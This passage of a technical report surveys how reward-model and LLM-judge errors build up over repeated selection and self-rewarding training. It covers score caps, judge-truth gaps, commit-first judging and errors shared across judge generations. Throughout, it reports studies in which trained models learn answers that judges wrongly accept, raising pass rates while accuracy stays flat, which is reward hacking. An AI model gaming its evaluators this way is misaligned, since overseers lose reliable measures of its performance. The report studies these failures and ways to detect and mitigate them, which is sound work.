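No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured the tail of the errors made by a current reward model or chat-model judge, though several come close. Zhang and colleagues write that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy-tailed rewards artificially for one experiment. In another, they attacked a reward model by changing tokens and got heavy-tailed scores, which they attribute to weaknesses in the model. Such attacks can expose large errors but do not show how often an ordinary selection loop would encounter them.

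In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of a reward model's scores for each of 500 prompts and found large differences between them. But they scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail "heavy" when many answers scored close to the maximum, so their results do not show whether errors can become very large. The results do suggest that pooling scores from different prompts, as a single overall test does, could hide prompts on which the judge behaves unusually.

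Tail estimates can also be badly wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied a toxicity classifier to text from four chat models, with 30,000 prompts for each. The classifier's probabilities seemed to have very heavy tails, which is impossible for numbers that cannot exceed 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, a scale without that limit, the tails looked light. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to change the tail considerably, but in the full experiment the difference shrank by a factor of about 30. Zhou also scored text by how low a probability a language model assigned to each token, but the standard tail model did not fit those scores.

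Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues avoided the first problem because their reward models' scores had no fixed upper limit. However, they did not run the systematic check Zhou recommends, which tests whether estimates stay stable across cutoffs.

Gui and colleagues suggest a test that comes closer to measuring the error itself. A developer collects answers known to be wrong and plots, for each score, the logarithm of the share of answers that score higher. If wrong answers all have the same true value, their scores differ only because of the judge's errors. The plot approaches a straight downward line if the errors are exponential, keeps getting steeper if they follow a bell curve, and flattens out if they are heavy-tailed.

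Even this test can miss a rare problem. Suppose the judge makes heavy-tailed errors on only one answer in 10,000. A sample of 16,000 answers would contain one or two such errors, too few to show the shape of the tail. Five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to choosing from 1,024 answers, and the chance that these include at least one affected answer is about 10%. After seven rounds, the chance is 81%.

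## What a ceiling on scores changes

A judge that marks answers from 1 to 10 can never overrate one by more than nine points, so it cannot make the enormous errors that come to dominate selection when errors are heavy-tailed. Most language-model judges have such a limit. They typically mark on a five-point scale (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*), and others only accept or reject. The judge can still be wrong about the answers it marks highest, which are the ones repeated selection favours.

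### Ties at the top of the scale

Many judges use only the upper part of their scale. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges score pairs of answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Scoring out of five, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%. On a ten-point scale, 27.1% of pairs still tied. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems out of ten. Scores from two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale.

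A judge model assigns a probability to each possible score before it writes one, so two answers with the same score may still differ in the judge's assessment. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that different sets of probabilities can produce the same score. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, recovers some of the detail lost in a single score.

Judges that work from a checklist have a ceiling too, because their score is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, which cannot exceed 1. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an excellent answer and a merely great one can easily tie on such a list.

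### The value of top-marked answers

If training only changes how often the model gives each answer, a loop with an unchanged judge ends with the answers that had the top mark from the start, in their original proportions, as Ferbach and colleagues proved. The final true value is therefore

E[V | U = top mark],

averaged over the base model's answers. Suppose the base model's kettle answers are worth 6 on average, and the judge gives one in five of them a 10. If those answers are worth 7 on average, the loop ends at 7. If they are worth 5, it ends at 5, and selection has made the model worse.

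When top marks are common, selection quickly pushes scores to the ceiling. If one answer in five starts with the top mark, best-of-4 raises the share of top-marked answers to 59% after one round and 97% after two, and further rounds change almost nothing.

A developer can estimate the final value before round one by having people rate some of the base model's top-marked answers. Iyengar (2026) derives the matching results for picking one answer from a growing number of candidates in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. The chance that the pick is correct approaches the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts or, if the judge gives grades, among those with the top mark. Iyengar estimates both shares from answers known to be right or wrong, typically 8 to 64 per task.

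Selection happens separately for each request, so the scores need to be averaged within each request first. A small sample can also miss rare top scores that would turn up over several rounds of selection.

Picking the answer with the highest score can be more or less accurate than picking one that a judge accepts, depending on the questions. In Iyengar's tests on MATH-500, a set of math problems, the answer with the highest combined score from many judges was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when picking among answers that a judge accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the answer with the highest combined score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single accept-or-reject call.

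Zhang, Wang and colleagues reach a related conclusion for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They calculate what happens when a judge ranks some answers in reverse order. If the reversed answers are the best ones, the model's win rate collapses as it moves away from the base model. If the judge ranks the best 10% correctly and misgrades the rest, the model soon comes close to the ideal result.

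### Capping a score that has no limit

Reward models usually have no highest score, but a developer can add a cap by treating every score above some level as equal to that level. The table shows results with a cap for the earlier best-of-4 loop with Pareto errors. Without a cap, true value in that loop peaked at 1.19 in round two and then fell back towards zero.

| Cap on the score | Share of base outputs at the cap | Final true value |
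|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.18 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.27 |
| None | – | 0 |

Capping scores at 2 works better than stopping the uncapped loop at its best round, and the result holds no matter how many rounds follow. Capping them at 10 gives much less protection, because most outputs that reach that score do so because the judge made a large error.

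The cap has to apply to each score. Suppose a developer instead squashes only the average score, with a function σ that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and trains the model to maximise

σ(average score) − β · KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues point out that if the errors are heavy-tailed, then every near-optimal model has a true value close to the base model's. The first term can never exceed 1, and a model can bring it close to 1 with a few outputs that have enormous scores, while adding almost no divergence. Any real improvement would lose more through added divergence than it could gain in the first term.

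In the earlier Pareto example, making 0.1% of outputs score above 10,000 raised the average by 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. If the developer first caps every score at 10, the same change raises the average by less than 0.01 points.

A cap also hides real differences above it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Investment returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with limits on its reward has no reason to account for huge gains or losses. Kwa and colleagues also note that clipping can be harmless when the original reward was not the true goal, and researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1 when they train agents on Atari games.

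When the judge's errors are light-tailed, a cap can do much more harm than good. If the errors follow the same bell curve as true value, ten uncapped rounds of best-of-4 raise true value by 3.45, but with a cap of 2 the gain never exceeds 1.32. Choosing a cap therefore requires some idea of how large the judge's errors get.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several limits on the score used to train a 2-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the trained model's answers against the starting model's. With the raw score, the trained model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark fell to almost zero as its score rose. Applying a sigmoid to the difference between each answer's score and a reference answer's gave a length-adjusted win rate of 71%. A fixed ceiling of 5 also reduced the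 damage.

Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average again gave a win rate of zero, possibly because that limit rises along with the scores. But a moving limit does not always fail, since rescaling scores by the lowest and highest so far gave a win rate of 67%.

### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to write new answers that deserve a low mark but get a high one. Zhou (2026) measured this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using judges that accept or reject each answer. The main experiment trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with each model serving as its own judge. Zhou turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and required a short structured answer, which kept accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to assess.

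In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answers. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question, making the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A hidden check compared final answers with the correct ones, but its results never reached the judge or the training program.

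Zhou ran the main experiment with three random seeds and tested the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,319 new questions. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In longer, five-round runs, also with three seeds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy hardly changed.

The judge was changing too, because it was the model in training. Zhou therefore gave answers from before and after training to the original, frozen judge. On a smaller set of 128 questions, that judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The newly convincing answers were shorter on average, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the change.

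In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with the exact-match check and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. The inflated pass rate therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO alone.

With a different model, Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose in only three of five runs, from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86. Accuracy stayed flat in all five. Whether a loop finds these errors within two rounds can therefore depend on chance.

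### How large the gap can get

Let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is then a·r + (1 − a)·w. Subtracting the accuracy gives the judge-truth gap:

gap = (1 − a)·w − a·(1 − r).

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts right answers that fail. The first is at most 1 − a, because w cannot exceed 1, and the second only lowers the gap. Therefore

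gap ≤ 1 − accuracy.

For marks out of ten, the same reasoning limits the gap to 10 minus the average true value. This limit does not stop accuracy from falling, and it rises if accuracy falls.

In the main experiment the gap was already 0.51 before training, so the loop added less than a third of the final 0.735. Zhou compared the final gap with the limit in several settings, using accuracy before training:

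| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion model, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8-billion model, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4-billion model, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4-billion model, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct. The gap with reasoning was small because few wrong answers were left. It does not show that the judge had improved, since after training the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers. A loop is most exposed to the judge's errors on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, where a developer might most want a judge's help.

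### What pure filtering would predict

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.964 of right answers and 0.651 of wrong ones. If training had only made accepted answers more common, accuracy would have approached

(0.209 × 0.964) / (0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651) = 0.28.

Instead it stayed near 0.20. The rough prediction is this report's calculation, not Zhou's. It pools all questions, although selection acts on each question separately. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, selecting among its answers cannot help.

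Pooling can exaggerate the benefit considerably. On GPQA, Iyengar used pooled rates to predict the gain from asking for nine judge verdicts per answer instead of one. With 64 candidates, the predicted gain was 10.0 percentage points and the real gain was 4.8. Zhou also took the judge's top choice from 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, without any training. The pooled formula predicts an accuracy above 0.4 for these picks, but accuracy rose only from 0.27 to 0.29, while the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.588. Even pure filtering might therefore have fallen well short of 0.28 on GSM8K.

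Zhou attributes the flat accuracy to training making wrong answers more acceptable instead of replacing them with right ones. The test results support this, because none of the test questions appeared in training, and filtering question by question would not have changed the answers to new questions. Something carried over from the training questions and raised the pass rate without raising accuracy. Accuracy was hard to teach in this setting anyway, since even the exact-match reward raised it by only 0.03.

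The prediction of 0.28 also assumes that the judge makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same answer. If its errors were independent in each round, the share of right answers would grow every time, and ten rounds of filtering with these rates would raise accuracy to about 93%. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with random errors. Wrong answers die out as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and noise only slows the process. Experiments that added artificial noise to the rewards for programming tasks confirmed this threshold. Zhou's judge easily met the condition, but accuracy stayed flat, which shows how much the result depends on the errors being independent.

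### Other judges accept the same mistakes

One might expect a second judge to catch errors that a model learned from the first. Zhou had several other judges grade the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. The figures are from the seed with the mildest effect.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the original judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
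| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring all three judges to agree helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. They unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, while independent judges would be expected to accept about 497. Zhou argues that all three respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible-looking answer is more likely to be accepted by every judge.

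When the unanimous verdict was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Graded scores with a ceiling can fail in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on checklist scores between 0 and 1, and compared the training judge's scores with those of three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the scores it gave kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its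 gain by step 450.

With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and HealthBench results kept improving. But other strong models, comparing whole answers without the checklist, preferred the base model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, so the stronger judge did not make up for what the checklist left out.

### Making the judge answer first

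Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself before marking and to reject answers when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own final answer first and accept only a matching one, it accepted 1.2% of them. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases.

A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The first judge's false acceptance rate was far higher, at 71.9%, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its own solution.

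Having the judge solve the problem before seeing the model's answer worked equally well. When Zhou used this judge's verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds. This prevented inflated scores, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

The protection depends on how well the judge can do the task. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

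In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found the same limit with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs over 12 rounds, and the two best from each round guided the next. Half of a program's score came from the judge and half from tests visible to the search. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

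| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge that answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed input. In one run, the final programs had an average score of 0.99 but passed a 0.667 share of the hidden tests, the same as the judge's program. In a separate test with the ordinary judge, converting the judge's part of the score to pass or fail did not prevent high-scoring failures either.

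A developer can check for this risk with little effort by having the judge attempt the tasks and testing its solutions. In Gozel's check, the judge solved the interval task once in three attempts and never solved the duration task. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task every time, and as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 faulty programs in 96. The study covers just four small tasks, two of which showed no effect. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

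Few developers seem to use this protection by default. Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge configurations from eight popular evaluation tools and found none that made the judge commit to its own answer first. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the answer it was grading already in view, which Zhou tried without success. Committing first requires an answer that the judge can match or test, such as a number or a program. It doesn't suit a task like writing instructions for descaling a kettle, where two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common.

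## When the judge descends from an earlier model

In many loops, the developer builds each round's judge from the model that the previous round produced. The new judge keeps some of its predecessor's mistakes, loses others and adds some of its own, whereas an unchanged judge makes the same mistakes in every round. How the errors add up over many rounds depends on how much of their error successive judges share.

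### Persistent and fresh error

The error of the judge in round t can be split into two parts, so that its score is

Uₜ = V + B + εₜ.

B is persistent error, which every judge in the line shares. If each judge overrates a confident tone and passes that bias on to the next, the overrating is part of B. The other part, εₜ, is fresh error, which is new with each judge. When one judge overrates an answer by chance, that error gives the answer no advantage with the next judge.

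Suppose that V, B and all the fresh errors are independent and follow bell curves over the base model's outputs, and that every judge's fresh error has the same variance. Under the e^score rule with many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by e to the power of that round's score. Together, t rounds multiply it by

e^(t·V) · e^(t·B) · e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂) · … · e^(εₜ).

As before, each factor shifts only its own part, and e^(k·Z) raises the average of Z by k·Var(Z). After t rounds, therefore:

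- true value has risen by t·Var(V);
- persistent error has risen by t·Var(B);
- each judge's fresh error has risen by Var(ε), however many rounds followed.

The latest judge's scores include its own fresh error but none of its predecessors'. Its judge-truth gap is therefore

t·Var(B) + Var(ε).

The table uses variances of 1 for true value, 0.25 for persistent error and 1 for fresh error. The last column shows an unchanged judge whose error has the same total variance, 1.25.

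| Round | True value | Gap with a new judge each round | Gap with an unchanged judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 12.5 |

After ten rounds, the latest judge's scores show a gain of 13.5, when the real gain is 10. Scores from an eleventh judge not used in the selection would show a gain of 12.5. Rescoring with a new judge from the same line therefore reveals the fresh error of 1 but not the persistent error of 2.5. Replacing the judge keeps the fresh part of the gap at a fixed size, but the persistent part grows without limit, even if Var(B) is small.

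These figures require more than 850 candidates per request, because ten rounds move the model 67.5 nats from the base model. In a best-of-4 loop, fresh error adds at most 1.03 of its standard deviations to the latest judge's gap, because that is the average of the largest of four draws. But fresh error also slows progress. Selection narrows the spread of true values while each new judge's fresh errors stay the same size, so choices in later rounds depend more on chance.

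### Judges that are partly alike

Real judges' errors may not have this simple structure. More generally, if errors are independent of true value, the latest judge's gap is the sum of the covariances between its error and the errors of all judges used so far, including its own. If every pair of judges' errors has the same correlation ρ, the gap is the same as if a persistent part made up a share ρ of the error variance. In the example above, ρ is 0.2.

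Inherited mistakes can also fade over the generations. Suppose neighbouring judges' errors correlate at 0.8, those of judges two rounds apart at 0.64, and so on. The gap is then

Var(X) · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(t−1)),

which never exceeds Var(X)/(1 − ρ). With an error variance of 1.25, the gap is 5.6 after ten rounds and never passes 6.25. If the correlation were 0.8 between all judges, however far apart, the gap would be 10.25 after ten rounds and 100.25 after a hundred.

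A developer who compared only neighbouring judges would measure 0.8 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer would need to compare distant judges, such as the first and the tenth, on answers whose true value is known.

### How selection can enlarge the shared error

The derivation treats B as fixed, but a judge that learns from answers its predecessor favoured may make the same mistake more strongly. Suppose the first judge overrates kettle answers that include a page about hard water. Training makes such answers more common, and the next judge, built from a model that has learned to write them, may rate them even higher.

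If each generation enlarged the persistent error by 10%, the error would contribute 9.4 to the gap after ten rounds instead of 2.5. True value would still rise by 10 under the e^score rule, but the growing error would make it rise more slowly in a best-of-4 loop.

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) measured this kind of drift in an artificial setting. Small neural networks wrote and judged sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there were only 4,096 possible outputs, and Sarr knew the true quality of each. The table shows the results at the end of training. Agreement is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

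| Judge | Average true quality | Agreement with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Updated along with the model | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten model updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Several judges, averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |

When the judge changed alongside the model, quality rose once and then stalled, while the judge's scores kept climbing. The judge became much less accurate, yet the model ended up about as good as with a frozen judge. Sarr attributes the stall partly to lost variety, since by the third iteration the model produced almost the same output every time. Averaging several judges barely improved agreement with true quality, as one would expect if the judges drifted in the same direction. The experiment involved no language, so it shows only that such drift can happen.

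### Models that score their own answers

In the self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the same model wrote answers and judged them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring answers. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new request and scored each one out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and repeated the process with the new model.

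The starting model in the table was trained only on the seed examples, so the experiment covers two rounds of selection. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. Judge accuracy is how often the model's scores ranked two answers in the same order as human raters did.

| Model | Win rate | Judge accuracy | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
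| Start | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Round 1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Round 2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model improved as a judge even though the new training data contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. Later models also did better against a baseline in a small blind comparison that the researchers rated themselves.

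However, judge accuracy was measured on a fixed set of answers, so it does not show how well each judge scored the longer answers its own model had started to write. Accuracy at the top of the scale matters most for selection, and it did not rise steadily. The answers to which the judge gave a perfect 5 were also the ones people ranked highest 41.5% of the time at the start, 44.3% after one round and 43.2% after two. Answer length more than doubled, which Yuan and colleagues note may have influenced the results. They left open whether the model was exploiting its own judgements.

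*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method with Llama 3 8B and a correction for length. Among answers with nearly the top score, the developer kept the shortest. Over four rounds, average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters, while the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%. Almost all of that gain came in the first three rounds. This human-written rule removed one part of the persistent error, but such rules work only for biases that someone has already noticed.

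The main method in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also trained the judge. The model judged the same answer several times, compared those judgements, and learned to prefer the ones it considered more accurate. The win rate reached 39.4% after four rounds. But the model also became more likely to prefer judgements that gave higher scores, and the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of this training. Better answers may explain part of the rise, but scores this close to the maximum make it harder to tell which answers are better.

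### Preferences that successive models share

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that a self-rewarding model has to pick a winner even when two answers are about equally good, and that training then treats this arbitrary choice as fact. Independent judges would often disagree about such a pair. A self-rewarding loop has no independent judge, so CREAM tries to find unreliable judgements by checking them against those of the previous round's model.

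Models of about 7 billion parameters give poor marks when asked for them in words, so Wang and colleagues used a score based on probabilities:

score = log(probability under the current model) − log(probability under the initial model).

This score is higher for whatever earlier training has made more likely. Under the e^score rule, it would double the log-ratio between the current and initial models every round, so an inherited mistake would grow along with genuine preferences.

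In each round, the model writes five answers per request, and the current and previous models both rank them. Kendall's τ measures how closely the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The method averages (τ + 1)/2 over all requests to get a consistency rate C. Training then gives weight C to the current model's preference and weight 1 − C to the opposite preference. Low agreement therefore weakens the training signal from every pair in the round rather than removing individual pairs.

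The main experiments used Llama 3 and Llama 2 and measured accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions with known answers. These are the averages for Llama 3:

| Round | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Plain self-rewarding ended almost 12 points below its starting accuracy. CREAM peaked in round three and then declined slowly. A version with a consistency rate set by hand reached only 81.3% in round two, so measuring agreement helped.

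The first round makes the explanation less clear, because C averaged 0.39, which gives more weight to the reversed preferences than to the original ones. This low figure may not reflect real disagreement, since the initial model cannot be scored relative to itself and the round therefore compared two different kinds of score. Wang and colleagues consider the figure acceptable.

### What agreement can remove

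Two judges from the same line share B, so they can agree because an answer is better or because both overrate it. The next table shows how much this matters for pairs of base-model answers. True value has a variance of 1, and each judge's error has a variance of 1.25. All the parts are independent and normally distributed. Either judge alone picks the better answer 73% of the time.

| Persistent share of the error | Pairs on which the judges agree | Better answer chosen on those pairs |
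|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 86% |
| 20% | 69% | 84% |
| 80% | 85% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 73% |

Agreement between judges helps only to the extent that the error is fresh. If all the error is persistent, the judges always agree and the check achieves nothing. High agreement can therefore be a bad sign. In CREAM, consistency rose from 0.39 to 0.92 in the second round and stayed above 0.8, but accuracy fell after the third round.

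The results suggest that the weaker model, Llama 2, had more shared error. Plain self-rewarding lowered its average accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. With an external reward model and the correct answers to guide the scoring, Llama 2 reached 59.4%. Checking for agreement between generations therefore prevented most of the damage from self-rewarding but provided little of the knowledge the model lacked. Wang and colleagues also tried measuring consistency against the external reward model instead of the previous model. This change raised Llama 2's accuracy after one round from 48.8% to 50.2% but made almost no difference for Llama 3.

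A longer loop shows more clearly how agreement can fail as a check on correctness. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), one model proposed questions about images and another answered them, and training used only questions on which their answers agreed. A separate 27-billion-parameter model estimated that 68.5% of the proposed answers were correct in round one, but only 43.6% in round eight. Results on four benchmarks peaked by round six and then declined. If the questions also became harder, the checking model may have made more mistakes, so the true fall in correct answers could be smaller.

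### A guarantee about confidence

A mathematical result from early 2026 seems more promising. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that rewards its own answers and proves that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, not a written judgment, and a KL penalty keeps each new model close to the last.

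Rewarding probable answers makes them even more probable. With a penalty of one point per nat, the exact solution squares every answer's probability and rescales the total to one. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. The wrong answer becomes 1.8 times as common as the right one after one round, 10 times as common after three and about 10,000 times as common after five.

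Their first theorem concerns a single round. It measures the starting model by

κ₀ = the average over requests of 1/(probability of the most likely answer).

A model whose top answer always has a probability of 1% has a κ₀ of 100. Long answers can make κ₀ enormous. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of at most 0.9, κ₀ is at least 37,000. A round fails on a request if the new model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less. For some difficult cases, the failure rate of any such method is at least about

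(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)^½,

where n is the number of training samples and |Π| the number of models that training could choose from. A hesitant model therefore needs many samples to become decisive in one round.

The second theorem covers T rounds. The share of requests on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

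Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top answer to any request, and γ is the smallest lead of a top answer over the runner-up, in log-probability. The whole expression shrinks at the rate 1/√n as the number of samples grows, while more rounds shrink only the second term in the brackets. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, that term falls by a factor of about 3.3 per round.

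Further rounds can at most halve the limit, because the fading term starts out no larger than the permanent one. Since c covers every request and every model, including the first, 1/√c is never smaller than √κ₀. The permanent term still depends on the starting model, through c.

The larger problem is that both theorems concern the answer the model itself considers most likely, and neither includes the answer's true value. In the example with probabilities of 40% and 30%, the loop succeeds by this standard when the model becomes certain of the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues say that early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorems do not establish this, because they show only that the model becomes confident, and it can become confident in a bias that every generation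 shares.

In Zhou's self-judging experiment, described above, the pass rate rose in just this way while accuracy stayed flat.

### Essays that a model revises and marks itself

Shared error can also build up without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise college application essays while a second copy of the same model gave marks and advice. They started with 23 human-written essays and had each revised five times under each of four conditions, giving 92 essay sequences per model. Three people marked every version from 1 to 10, using the same criteria as the model, without seeing the other versions.

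With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. People saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later revisions.

Pan and colleagues also gave each essay to a copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier drafts and comments. Its marks stayed close to the human ones, so sharing an underlying model was not enough to cause the inflation. The four conditions differed in how many earlier revisions the writer and the judge could see. When both saw the same number, there was a clear gap between the judge's marks and the human ones, and it was wider with three revisions than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant.

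They suggest that a writer and judge with the same model and the same context misread the criteria in the same way. Part of the error would then persist within a conversation but change from one conversation to the next, and a new judge without the history could detect it. The experiment always used the same model in both roles, so it does not show whether a different model would have been a better judge. It also tested revising one essay at a time rather than selecting among several.

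Not every judge favours its own model's writing, though this bias is sometimes blamed for such results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three were close to neutral. When all the candidates come from one model, a general preference for its style raises every score equally and does not affect the choice.

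### Training the judge on something other than its own scores

If a judge learns from preferences that it produced itself, its mistakes become its training data. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, avoid this by building pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. One model, the challenger, learns to set difficult tasks, and another, the solver, learns to answer them. The judge then trains on two kinds of pair:

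- the solver's answer is labelled better than the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering;
- an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is labelled better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The system kept improving for at least ten iterations, while two earlier methods without such a judge began to decline after two iterations. It also did better than a version with a frozen judge. Part of the success may come from the starting judge, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose preferences did not come from the solver.

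The labels can also be wrong, because the method assumes that assembled answers are better instead of relying on the judge's own judgments. An assembled answer is often more complete, but it may also be longer or repeat itself. A judge trained with it always labeled the winner could learn to reward length, which would be a new source of persistent error.

The choice of answers used to train the judge also matters. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found larger gains from updating an evaluator on the latest model's answers than from continuing to train it on the original model's. The latter sometimes made the evaluator worse. Training on up-to-date answers makes new outputs less unfamiliar to the judge, but it does not correct a mistaken preference about them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and its judge can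 adapt to each other until they settle on a new form of the same failure.

### Two selectors with different preferences

In all of these loops, one line of judges decides which answers are kept. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop with two selectors whose preferences differ. The owner of a model selects some of its outputs, and the next model trains on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them, and the selected outputs enter the data for the following round. Both selectors use the e^score rule, and their preferences never change.

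The long-run result depends on which outputs each selector scores highest:

| The two sets of top-scored outputs | What survives, according to the theorems |
|---|---|
| Identical | That set, in the base model's proportions |
| Overlapping | Only the outputs in both sets |
| Entirely separate | The owner's top outputs that the public likes best |

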